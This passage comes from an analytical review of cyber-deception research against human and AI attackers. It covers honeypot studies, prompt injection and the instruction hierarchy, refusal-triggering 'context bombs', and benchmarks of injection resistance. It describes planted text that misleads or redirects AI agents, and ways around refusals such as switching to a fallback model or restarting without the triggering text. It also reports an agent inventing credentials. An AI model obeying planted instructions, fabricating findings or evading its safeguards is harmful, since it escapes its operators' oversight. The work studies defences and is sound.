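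Responses varied with the kind of bait. Participants tried to exploit a file called backup.tar.gz in 61% of answers. They tried to exploit passwords.txt in 46% of answers, but identified it as a trap in 49%. Very few answers marked a fake address for writing to a log as either a target or a trap. The best bait in this experiment therefore looked valuable without too obviously being a trap.

Kahlhofer and colleagues also tested whether bait distracts people from real weaknesses. They showed the same people items with a real weakness and copies of those items with bait added. Participants marked the real weakness in 87 of 216 answers (40%) without bait and in 68 of 216 (31%) with it. The researchers report the relative drop, which is 22%.

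This is evidence of diversion with a proper comparison, and participants could mark as many lines as they liked, so choosing the bait didn't stop them from also marking the real weakness. But the result covers only five kinds of bait, and only two of them had a significant effect on their own. The pooled test also treats every pair of answers as independent, although one person could supply several. The questionnaire recorded only a first look, with a median of 19 seconds per item, while an attacker whose first attempt fails can go back and read the text again.

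The 37% comes from participants who all knew that some items contained traps and who lost nothing by being wrong. Most of the professionals also built security products. Criminals might take the bait more often if they don't expect it, or less often if they fear setting off an alarm.

### Bait designed around particular biases

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has tried to make bait more effective by designing it around known biases in human judgement. It began awarding contracts for this work, the ReSCIND programme, in early 2024, according to Washington Technology's *IARPA makes awards in 4-year effort studying hacker psychology* (2024). IARPA wants "sensors" that detect a bias from an attacker's activity and "triggers" that provoke it. IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* lists Ferguson-Walter as the programme's manager, so the programme isn't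 an independent check on the earlier work.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger experiments, from the ReSCIND project GAMBiT. In it, 61 skilled attackers had two eight-hour days on the network of an invented small business. Only 13 of the network's 38 machines were on a usable route to the most valuable data. The triggers included accounts whose names wrongly suggested administrator rights and a file of login details that an earlier attacker seemed to have left behind.

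Beltz and colleagues mainly compared 20 attackers on a network without triggers with 22 on a network with them. Attackers without triggers aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 50% for those with triggers (p = .003). Attackers without triggers also got further, but this difference was barely significant (p = .0495), and most people never got past the second of 12 stages. The two groups were run in different months, so they may have differed in ways other than the triggers.

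The larger problem is that the control network had no planted material. The result suggests that attackers spend time on what defenders plant, as Tularosa had already suggested. To show that targeting a bias adds anything, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that faced the same amount of ordinary bait.

In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues studied a single bias, the tendency to ignore how common something is in general when judging a particular case. Each of their 33 attackers spent an hour on each of two networks. Both networks had a recently updated server running a program so old that it looked out of place. On one network, this server also held about 20 files resembling the data the attackers were looking for.

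With those files present, the median number of interactions with the odd server rose from 40 to 104, which gave defenders more chances to detect the attackers. But attackers stole just as many of the real target files (p = .55).

The evidence for the bias itself is poor. Attackers who scored worse on a standard test of it were no more affected by the lure. The odd server was also present both times, so the change came from the added files. When Bhat and colleagues later surveyed 23 of the attackers, most knew that such old programs were rare on updated servers. Attacking one anyway wasn't necessarily an error of judgement, because a scan had shown that the program was there, trying it took a few minutes, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

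Results from hacking competitions are even less clear. In *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) ran puzzles at events in Bangkok and Turin. They showed some players log files that repeatedly mentioned a web page with no weakness in it, hoping the players would attack that page first. At both events, the logs made no significant difference to which page players tried first.

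In one of the two puzzles, players in Bangkok who saw the misleading logs spent 31 seconds per visit on the harmless page, compared with 9.5 for those who didn't (p = .016). That p-value fits a test on about 50 observations, but only 16 people took part, so the researchers seem to have counted each visit as if it came from a different person. They call their results "slightly contradictory". Each player had only about two hours for six puzzles. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* that such contests aren't sufficient for studying how attackers think.

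Defenders might still benefit from knowing what kind of person they face. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, reanalysed data from 33 GAMBiT attackers and found that those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did less scanning and more lateral movement. They suggest that thinking style may matter more than expertise or the triggers. However, their model tested whether thinking style changed the mix of techniques, while it tested expertise and the triggers only for an effect on the total number.

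The counts also varied 3.6 times as much as the model assumes. This makes the model's p-values too small, although Kim and colleagues argue the opposite. After a standard rough correction, none of the 12 individual effects they report would be significant, but two of their four overall tests would be.

### What suspicion looks like in people

People whose attacks fail tend to look for an ordinary explanation first. In the pilot's first event, the testers blamed themselves ("I didn't type that right") or their tools ("This exploit isn't reliable"). One of the deceived Moonraker participants said the hardest part was that "I couldn't tell if it was me or the network."

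When Shade and colleagues directly asked the deceived group afterwards whether the system had tried to deceive them, only 41% thought it had. This group reported more confusion and surprise than the control group, but the groups did not differ significantly in frustration or doubt. People can evidently be confused by a network for two hours without suspecting deception.

Those who do become suspicious often suspect the wrong things. Honeyquest participants saw traps in 9% of their answers about neutral items, or about two false alarms for every three pieces of bait they recognised. The two lines most often marked as traps were a fake developer token, which was bait, and an odd but harmless joke about penguins that a real website had sent along with its pages.

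On a network, checking such oddities takes time. During the pilot's third event, the testers searched for machines that looked or behaved unusually and labelled some of them decoys with very high confidence. The team never realized that every machine was real.

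## Why language models can be steered by text they read

The testers in the pilot searched for decoys because the researchers had told them that decoys were there. They presumably wouldn't have obeyed a note in a file on one of the machines telling them to stop, but a language model that reads such a note sometimes does. This happens because of how a model takes in text, and it gives defenders ways to influence an AI agent that they don't have with a person.

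### Instructions and files in one sequence

Suppose the haulage firm uses an agent for office work, and a dispatcher asks it to read notes.txt and list Friday's deliveries. A driver has typed four deliveries into the file, followed by a line he meant for the dispatcher: "Please also cancel the Leeds run."

When the agent opens the driver's file, the text is added to the model's context after the firm's standing instructions and the dispatcher's request. Software splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), a paper on defending networks against AI agents, represents a conversation as the single sequence S, P₁, R₁, P₂, R₂ and so on, where S is the standing instructions, each P is something given to the model, such as the driver's file, and each R is one of the model's responses. The model calculates P(tₙ₊₁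 | t₁, …, tₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The formula does not record who wrote each token, so the driver's line enters the calculation in the same way as the dispatcher's request.

The program uses special tokens to mark where each part begins, such as a user's message or a tool's output. But these markers are also tokens, and they affect the model only because it was trained on many examples in which a good response meant obeying instructions after one marker and treating the text after another as information. A well-trained model will probably list the four deliveries and mention that the driver wants a run cancelled. Training makes it less likely that the model will cancel the run, but doesn't rule it out.

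Ordinary language models lack the separate slot for data that databases provide. To look up a customer, a carefully written website sends the database the command in one slot and the customer's name in another. The database only compares whatever the customer typed with other names and never runs it as a command.

Even a separate slot would only partly solve the problem, since people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. If the dispatcher asks it to install a program according to the manual, she wants it to carry out the commands in the manual. Whether a sentence is an instruction or data depends on what she meant, and the model has to work that out from the text.

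### Priority that a model has to learn

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines instruction-data separation for models that answer a single prompt. It also offers an approximate measure that needs only the model's written answers, so researchers can apply it to commercial models whose workings they can't inspect.

An experimenter can measure how well a model separates instructions from data with a small probe, such as "name a colour". The experimenter puts the probe among the instructions in one trial and inside the text to be processed in another. A model with perfect separation names a colour only in the first trial. Suppose a model names a colour in 90 of 100 cases when the probe is an instruction, and in 27 of those 90 when the probe is in the data. It didn't act on the probe in the data in the other 63, so its separation score is 63 out of 90, or 70%. The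 experimenter leaves out the ten cases where the model didn't follow the probe as an instruction, because a model that can't carry out the probe at all would otherwise look perfectly safe.

The 2024 paper also compares three ways to improve separation: rewriting the prompt by hand, using software to search for a better prompt, and training the model further. All three change how the model weighs the text, but none adds a barrier like the database's second slot.

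AI companies train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's standing instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text from a file or web page. Prompt injection is an attempt to get around this hierarchy by placing text where a model will read it and wording it so that the model treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest flagship model, distinguishes two forms. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party tries to use text to redirect the agent beyond what the user requested. Defenders can use only the indirect form against an intruder's agent, because they can't type into the intruder's prompt.

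The instruction hierarchy is a problem for defenders because the intruder writes the agent's highest-priority instructions, while text in a decoy has the lowest priority. A model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will ignore any instruction from the defender, so training that protects ordinary users from malicious web pages also protects an intruder's agent from instructions planted in decoys.

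### False facts, orders and refusals

Planted text can make an agent believe something false. For example, a server's greeting might falsely give the version number of old software, so the agent wastes time on attacks that only work on that version. The agent is still trying to do what its operator asked. People can be fooled this way too, and all the decoys in the experiments on human attackers relied on it.

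Planted text can also make an agent follow instructions. If a file contains an instruction to report the task as complete, and the agent does so although the task is unfinished, the prompt injection has succeeded. People sometimes follow forged orders too, but usually because they are wrong about who sent them. A burglar who finds a note from the householder telling him to leave knows that he doesn't work for the householder.

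Finally, planted text can trigger a refusal. AI companies train many models not to help with certain topics, and some also run separate filters that block requests containing forbidden material. If an agent steals a file that contains a few lines on such a topic, those lines may end the run. A human red teamer who found the same lines might be alarmed and call the client, but his tools would still work.

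One way to classify a case is to imagine an agent that takes orders only from its operator and never refuses. If this agent would still go wrong, the cause is a false fact. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, for example, planted a message describing a command that supposedly exploited a weakness in the company's systems but instead downloaded and ran the defender's program on the attacker's computer. All three attack tools they tested ran the command. The agents could have done so simply because they expected it to help with the break-in, although running a command found in a file resembles injection.

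### Misleading an agent without giving it orders

Only one of the 15 techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* requires prompt injection. Most of the others rely on false information or on weaknesses in how models handle text. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues wrote 249 messages and planted them in 17 kinds of material an intruder might read, including file names, web pages and login greetings. They tested three attack tools with four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the planted text succeeded in 55% to 68% of trials, depending on the model.

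These rates are less impressive than they sound. A technique based on false information counted as successful if the false statement ended up in the tool's running notes about its target. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since any careful attacker would write down what a server reports about itself. The measure is closer to counting attackers who touch a decoy than to measuring how much time they lose on it.

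The researchers' smaller tests are better evidence of changed behaviour. In one, they gave the attack tool PentestGPT access to a file server where a folder with a private-sounding name held 250 more, each nested inside the last. In 20 trials, the tool consistently went to the bottom. In another test, the first of three files referred the reader to the second for a password, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. GPT-4o noticed the loop but went round again to "double check", an early example of the recognition-action gap. After three rounds it began inventing hidden files, and after eight it invented credentials.

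Another test exploited PentestGPT's to-do list. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues started with one obviously valuable task, which was to use a working login, and gradually added worthless ones. When the list reached about 60 tasks, the tool chose the right one only around 20% of the time, although that task was still in the model's context. A person might also lose track of 60 leads, but probably wouldn't overlook a login already known to work.

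Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that these weaknesses come from the basic design of language models and will probably persist. This may be true of the models' reliance on unverified text, since an intruder has little else to go on. The argument is less convincing for the to-do list, which is part of PentestGPT, because another program could keep a shorter one. The models also date from 2024, and newer agents are much stronger attackers, so the tendency to follow one lead to the end could well have weakened.

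The largest test used 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times with ten planted items and three times without. It never got in when the items were present, and the paper's abstract describes this as a 100% success rate in protecting the machines. But without the items, the agent also never got into four of the machines, and it completed every stage of the break-in at least once on only five. A fairer summary still shows a large difference, with the agent exploiting a way in on 14 of 33 attempts without the planted items and on none of 33 with them.

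The researchers also tried rewriting their messages as prompt injections. This helped with a few techniques, such as telling the agent that a machine has no weaknesses, but it generally made the messages less effective. Often the model or its provider detected the manipulation and refused. Even with models from 2024, a plain false statement often worked better than an order.

An attacker who knows about these tricks can warn the AI agent about them. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave PentestGPT a prompt that described the tricks and told it to avoid them, the planted text's success rate fell from 84% to 1%. But the tool also rejected 94% of the clean samples. One of the warned human testers in the Tularosa Study reacted similarly, thinking that every machine could be a honeypot.

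A majority vote among several detectors worked better for the attacker, cutting the traps' success rate to 14% while rejecting 25% of clean samples. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues still consider this impractical, because the chance of falling for at least one of ten traps would be 1 − (1 − 0.1419)¹⁰, or 78%. This assumes that the traps work independently, but a detector that spots one planted message will probably spot others like it. The attacker would also keep three quarters of the genuine leads, and may need only one.

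### Planted text that triggers a refusal

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* includes two versions of the refusal technique. One plants a question on a dangerous topic in a login greeting, and the other plants a notice forbidding security tests on the machine. Both led a model to stop. A human red teamer might also stop on reading the notice, to check whether the machine was part of the job, but a criminal would have no reason to.

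Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, tested refusal triggers on newer models in July 2026. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had published a defensive use of such text the year before, though *Context Bombs* (Tracebit, 2026) describes the company's own use as the first that Tracebit knows of.

Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. It told five models to act as red teamers and do as much damage as possible without destroying anything. In one condition the account had no decoys, and in the other it had a single canary, a fake secret that contained the refusal-triggering text. Tracebit didn't tell the models about deception in either condition. It scored 152 runs across the two conditions.

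With the canary, the share of runs in which agents gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%, and the share in which they completed at least one attack path fell from 91% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, went from gaining administrator access in 93% of runs to none. The weakest effect Tracebit highlights was on Kimi K2.6, which went from completing an attack path in 80% of runs to 22%.

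The trap worked best against the most serious attacks. An agent could sometimes complete a minor action before finding the secret, but taking over the whole account nearly always involved enough exploring to find it. Every run that completed an attack path also set off a canary alert.

Such a large effect is unlikely to be chance, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller one in practice. If Tracebit divided its runs evenly, each model had only about 15 in each condition, and a model with a true success rate of up to about 18% could plausibly fail all 15. Tracebit also tried many texts in a small simulated account, discarded most, and used only the best in the main test. Most texts that trigger a refusal on their own fail in the middle of an attack, when tens of thousands of other tokens surround them. Tracebit also matched topics to models, with dangerous biology working best against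 Western models and Chinese politics against Chinese ones. A defender who doesn't know which model an intruder uses would have to guess or plant several texts.

The experiment also had no condition with an ordinary canary, so the decoy itself may have helped stop the agents. However, Cox (2026) notes in *Context bombs*, Tracebit's announcement of the results, that agents in Tracebit's earlier tests kept working after they set off canaries. The effects of refusal and injection are harder to separate, because Tracebit combined many of its texts with standard injection techniques. Some agents may have stopped partly because the text ordered them to pay attention to it.

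Attackers also have ways around refusals. In his post *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the security writer Bruce Schneier points out that the method works only on agents with guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse. He expects more attackers to run unrestricted models on their own machines. Tracebit hasn't tested models with their refusals removed. An attacker could also have the program switch to another model after a refusal, or restart without the text that triggered it.

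Some commercial services already switch models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, an older model can take over when a filter for cyberattacks or biology blocks a request to Fable 5.1. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, thezvi reports that Fable 5.2 also falls back to an older model. On such a service, planted text on a forbidden topic might leave the intruder with a weaker agent without stopping the attack. Tracebit couldn't check this because Fable's guardrails prevented it from running the test.

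### How well models resist injected orders

Indirect prompt injection affects ordinary users as well as intruders, because agents now read strangers' emails, documents and code. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied it through a large public competition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The companies have a commercial reason to prevent it, and measured resistance to these attacks has risen quickly.

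In a late 2025 benchmark of agents working on realistic copies of websites, six leading models were still vulnerable in 25% of tasks on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to a page or its context often doubled these rates.

OpenAI's September 2026 results look much better. In its own tests, indirect injection succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% before. Direct injection, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded 0.01% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the earlier GPT-5.6 results, with low failure rates in chat but higher ones when attacks arrive through tools and outside content.

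OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. In one comparison, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But a model trained against GPT-Red may have learned to resist its particular style of attack, so the result may not carry over to a different attacker.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that compares models from different companies. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would produce at least one success about 38% of the time, nearly twice the actual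 figure. Sol is probably weak in some situations and fairly resistant in others, so repeating an attack where it is resistant gains little.

Anthropic's tests of coding agents show how much these figures depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column gives the results with Anthropic's probes, an extra safeguard that inspects tool output before the model acts on it. All the models had extended reasoning switched on.

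| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The same Opus 5 model went from resisting nearly every attempt to failing nine times out of ten, and its ranking relative to Fable 5.1 reversed. An older fallback model answered many of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the comparison is not purely between the two models. With the stronger attacker, all the successful attacks recorded for Fable 5.1 came through the fallback.

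Attack success rates are closer to zero in web browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's September test used attacks originally developed against an older Claude model. Across 110 browser environments, 2.09% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. The table shows why Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

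Software developer Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed, but concludes that this doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated approach would fail too. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, though models are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

A defender who wants to stop an intruder's agent is in a weaker position than Gray Swan's automated attacker, because she usually has to plant her text before she knows which model will read it, and she can't refine it over 200 attempts on the intruder's agent. But she can test it on popular models beforehand, as Tracebit did. Her injected instruction's chance of success probably falls somewhere in the very wide range between the low rates for familiar attacks and the high rates for attacks trained on the same scenarios.

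In these tests, the planted text usually tries to make an agent working for an honest user do harm, whereas a defender's planted text may ask an attacking agent to stop doing harm. A model trained to avoid harm might be more likely to follow the defender's text. The published resistance rates don't measure whether this is true, or how susceptible models are to false facts.

### What a perfect fix would leave open

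Suppose a model obeyed only its operator, and an intruder used it to attack the haulage firm. If the model found the fake payroll database, ignoring other people's instructions would not protect it from the deception, because the invented salaries contain no instructions. It would correctly treat the table as data and copy it.

The intruder can't protect the agent from deceptive text by telling it to ignore whatever the network reports, because he doesn't know which machines the firm has, what software they run or where it keeps its passwords. The agent has to find out by querying the firm's machines, and the security engineer controls some of the responses. Instruction-data separation would keep the agent from obeying instructions planted in those responses, but false information in them could still mislead it.

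The agent can check some of what it reads. It might compare the salaries with a stolen tax form, or try an exploit to see whether a server runs the software named in its greeting. But each check takes time, may set off an alert, and often relies on more information from the same network. A false detail is therefore most useful to a defender when the agent can't easily verify it without touching something she monitors. She also has to keep it from misleading her own staff.

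A defender can't write the attacker's prompt, but she can plant false information for the agent to read. For example, a false report that the network is full of decoys might change where the agent goes. False information can also lead the agent to reveal information of its own. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built honeypot services that require information before they release something the agent needs. One such service might require a written record of a proposed change before it releases login details. The agent writes the record because it treats the service as real and needs the login, so the trap doesn't depend on a successful injection.

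These traps are meant to identify which model is behind an attack. Different models write the same kind of record in different ways, and some services also ask the agent to name its model. Pasquini and colleagues picked the correct model out of 15 an average of 90% of the time. When they told six models to give a false name, the stated names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the model. The agents still filled in the form because they needed what they expected to get by completing it.

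## People and models shown the same bait, June 2026

The agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested could hardly avoid the bait, because they had to get past the form to reach the login they needed. An attacker looking around a network usually has many things to try and can leave the suspicious ones alone. Kahlhofer and colleagues designed the Honeyquest questionnaire to study how people make that choice. In June 2026, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai published *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which they gave the same questionnaire to 21 language models.

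Horizon3 sells software that attacks customers' networks to find their weaknesses, and its chief executive promotes decoys as a defence against AI. The company summarised the study for security executives in a white paper, *Hacking the Hackers*. The main figures are useful, but some of the claims the company bases on them are wrong or overstated.

### The same items, many more marks

The models saw the same 174 items as the 47 human participants and could place the same marks. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) writes in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that every model received the same prompt and answered each item in a fixed format. The models answered each item in a single turn, with no tools and no memory of earlier items.

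Horizon3 counts 10,962 "attacker decisions", exactly three times 21 × 174, so each model presumably answered every item three times. A model's three answers to the same item will often be alike, so the study contains much less independent information than 10,962 separate decisions would. The people could stop at any time and answered an average of 76 items each. This doesn't distort the main comparison, because the human rate of taking the bait is still 37% after reweighting to match the models' mix of items.

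| Kind of text | Bait taken by people | Bait taken by models | Real risks marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| File listings | 42% | 82% | 51% |
| Server configuration files | 54% | 87% | none shown |
| Web server responses | 36% | 84% | 54% |
| Web requests | 30% | 70% | 26% |
| All items | 37% | 78.5% | 44% |

The models took the bait about twice as often as people did. They also marked 77.6% of the real risks for exploitation, compared with 44% for people, so poor judgement alone is unlikely to explain why they took the bait more often.

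The 37% is an average over all the human participants, so it doesn't support Horizon3's claim in the white paper that all 21 models took more bait than "the best human attackers". The web page for Horizon3's *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) uses the accurate phrase "human baseline". Both the white paper and the web page call the participants red teamers, although most of the professionals among them built security products.

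Another comparison in the white paper mixes up two measures. Horizon3 reports that models took obvious bait, such as passwords and keys, 83–100% of the time, while people "recognize the same bait" 46–66% of the time. But the human figures match the rates at which people took such bait in *Honeyquest*: 66% for a file called private-key.pem, 52% for keys.json and 46% for passwords.txt. Comparing the rates at which models and people took the bait still leaves a large gap. Horizon3 uses the figures to argue that only humans are put off by bait that is too obvious, but people took each of these files more often than they took bait in general. The argument is stronger for passwords.txt alone, which people identified as a trap in about half of their answers.

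### Poor discrimination or a low threshold?

Models might take more bait because they are worse at telling traps from real risks, or because they mark more lines of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, can separate these explanations.

Suppose Ann marks 80% of the real risks and 20% of the traps, Ben marks 80% of both, and Carl marks 20% of both. Only Ann can tell risks from traps. Ben takes four times as much bait as Carl because he marks lines more readily, not because he is worse at telling risks from traps.

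In the theory, each line gives the attacker an impression of how promising it is, and the attacker marks the line if the impression is strong enough. Impressions vary, even among real risks. In the usual version of the theory, they follow one bell curve for real risks and another for traps. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for Ben and Carl, because each has the same curve for real risks and traps. The threshold, written c, is how strong an impression must be for the attacker to mark a line, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. The attacker marks readily if c is negative and holds back if it is positive.

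Both numbers can be worked out from two percentages. Let H be the share of real risks that the attacker marks (hits) and F the share of traps (false alarms). The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The values below are the present author's own arithmetic from the published percentages, not a result that Horizon3 reports in its white paper.

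| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Real risks marked, H | 44% | 77.6% |
| Traps marked, F | 37% | 78.5% |
| z(H) | −0.15 | 0.76 |
| z(F) | −0.33 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Threshold, c | 0.24 | −0.77 |

Sensitivity, the ability to tell traps from other lines, is very low for both groups, at about 0.2 for people and about 0.0 for the models. Their thresholds for marking a line are about one standard deviation apart, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in bait taken. With the human threshold and their own sensitivity, the models would take the bait about 41% of the time, close to the human rate of 37%. On this reading, the models mark far more lines than people do but are hardly any worse at identifying the traps.

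The calculation is only illustrative. The human 44% comes from 461 answers about items with a real risk, and the 37% from 1,561 answers about items with bait. Separate denominators are normal in signal detection, but the two sets of items should differ only in what the attacker is trying to detect. These sets also differed in other ways, since the configuration files contained bait but no real risks. Horizon3 doesn't define the denominator for the models' 77.6% in its white paper. Pooling respondents with different thresholds also tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is.

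Perhaps nobody could have scored much higher. Kahlhofer and colleagues modelled some of their traps on real weaknesses, and warn in *Honeyquest* that it's often impossible to tell the two apart without knowing how the system works. People did best on web server responses, where their sensitivity works out at about 0.5. Many of the real risks there were version numbers of very old software, and people had seen similar ones in the tutorial, which may have helped. On web requests, they marked bait slightly more often than real risks.

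A better test of the models' judgement would be how often they marked harmless lines. People found something to exploit in 44% of their answers about neutral items, but Horizon3's white paper gives no equivalent figure for models and doesn't report how many lines the models marked. People placed an average of 1.8 marks per answer on items with about a dozen lines each, judging by the share of lines containing bait. A model marking lines at random would have to mark more than nine of the dozen to take the bait 78.5% of the time, which seems unlikely for a model trying to answer sensibly. But a model that marked the four or five most valuable-looking lines in each item might reach the same rate quite easily.

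### Why the bait didn't distract the models

Prinos and colleagues also repeated, with models, the test of whether bait draws attention away from real weaknesses. Bait had made people 22% less likely to mark a real weakness. It made the models 9.9% more likely to mark one, but this change was not statistically significant. Horizon3 concludes that defenders should stop relying on decoys to draw AI attackers away from real targets.

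The models' low threshold for marking lines seems to explain the result better than speed or parallelism. An attacker who marks nearly everything that looks promising will mark the weakness whether or not there is bait next to it. The white paper's explanation is that "a parallelized agent simply grabs the bait and the real risk", and hrbrmstr likewise attributes the result to the speed and scale of AI attacks. But nothing in the experiment ran in parallel, and each model was just filling in a form. People were also free to mark both lines, and the bait still distracted them.

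If this is right, the diversion effect could return when an attacker has to choose what to do next. *Perry* provides some evidence of this from a live network, where it tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Without decoys, the agent stole data in 2 of 10 trials. With decoys deployed in three different ways, for ten trials each, it sent about 90% of its commands to decoys and never stole any data. Because there were so few thefts even without decoys, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so it's weak evidence that decoys prevent theft. But the share of commands sent to decoys clearly shows that the agent didn't take the bait and the real target with equal ease.

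### Naming the trap and attacking it anyway

The most surprising result in *Honeyquest for LLMs* is the recognition-action gap. When a model wrote that it suspected a trap, it still attacked the trap 73.4% of the time. It marked the trap as something to avoid 20% of the time, and presumably left it unmarked otherwise. In one example from *Hacking the Hackers*, a model calls a file named passwords.txt "an obvious honeypot" and then marks it for exploitation.

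The 73.4% figure is only about five percentage points below the overall rate of 78.5%, so suspicion seems to have made little difference to what the models did. Horizon3 goes further and claims that knowing about a trap "told us essentially nothing" about whether a model would resist it. It cites a rank correlation of 0.08 between recognition and avoidance (p = .73).

A correlation of 0.08 gives that p-value with 21 observations, so the researchers must have compared whole models rather than individual answers. They found that models which name traps more often don't avoid noticeably more of them, though with only 21 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. This doesn't show whether any one model is more likely to avoid the traps it names than the traps it misses. Testing that would require comparing the two kinds of answer within each model.

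Two of the models took the bait at similar rates but differed in how often their reasoning named a trap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took the bait 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick named one in 10% and took the bait 68% of the time. If each model's two percentages refer to the same answers, Opus 4.8 named a trap and still took the bait in at least 71% of them, while Maverick took the bait without naming a trap in at least 58%. An instruction to avoid anything suspicious might therefore change Opus 4.8's behaviour a great deal, but probably not Maverick's.

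However, a rate as high as 98% raises doubts about what counts as recognition, because Opus 4.8 may voice a suspicion in almost every answer. The trap marks that people placed on neutral items show how often their suspicions were wrong, but the white paper includes no such false-alarm rate for the models' written suspicions.

Three longer quotations in the white paper, which Horizon3 labels "fell for it", add to the doubt. In one, Opus 4.8 considers whether a planted line is bait and decides that it isn't, so it was simply fooled. In another, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, calls two lines honeypot-style canaries and then attacks a different line that it takes to be real. In the last, Claude Opus 4.7 marks a very old version of the Apache web server for attack while noting that it might be "a honeypot banner". Kahlhofer and colleagues list that version as a real risk,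 not a trap, so by the questionnaire's rules Opus 4.7 was right to attack it. None of the three shows a model recognising a trap and then attacking it. The passwords.txt example does, and there may be thousands like it in the data, but readers of the white paper can't check how the researchers sorted the examples.

Horizon3 also argues that more capable models are no better at resisting bait. This may be true across the whole group, since most of the four models that took the most bait are strong ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, at 92% each). But the rate fell with successive versions of Opus, from 92% for Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8. It also fell for OpenAI's models, from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. For Moonshot's models it rose, from 61% for the older Kimi K2 Thinking, the lowest rate of all, to 92% for Kimi K2.5. These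 families are too few to establish a trend, but a defender shouldn't assume that the June rates will hold for later models.

The highest figures have been quoted more widely than the average. In *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an article sponsored by Horizon3, Kantrowitz interviewed the company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, who said that an expert human clicks on decoys 37% of the time and AI does so 92% of the time. Antani was comparing the human average with the rate for the four most easily baited models, and none of the models had clicked on anything.

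### Are the models credulous?

The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* attributes the result to the "gullibility" of AI models. A gullible attacker believes the bait is real, but the questionnaire recorded which lines a model would attack, and an attacker can have good reasons to attack something that is probably a trap.

Suppose an intruder at the haulage firm finds a login and thinks there is an 80% chance that it's a canary. If a working login is worth 10 units to him and he would lose 1 by setting off an alarm, the expected value of trying it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so he should try it. If he would lose 5, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so he should leave it alone, even though his belief about the login is the same. In the questionnaire, there was no penalty for a wrong mark, so even a small chance that a line was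 real was reason enough to mark it.

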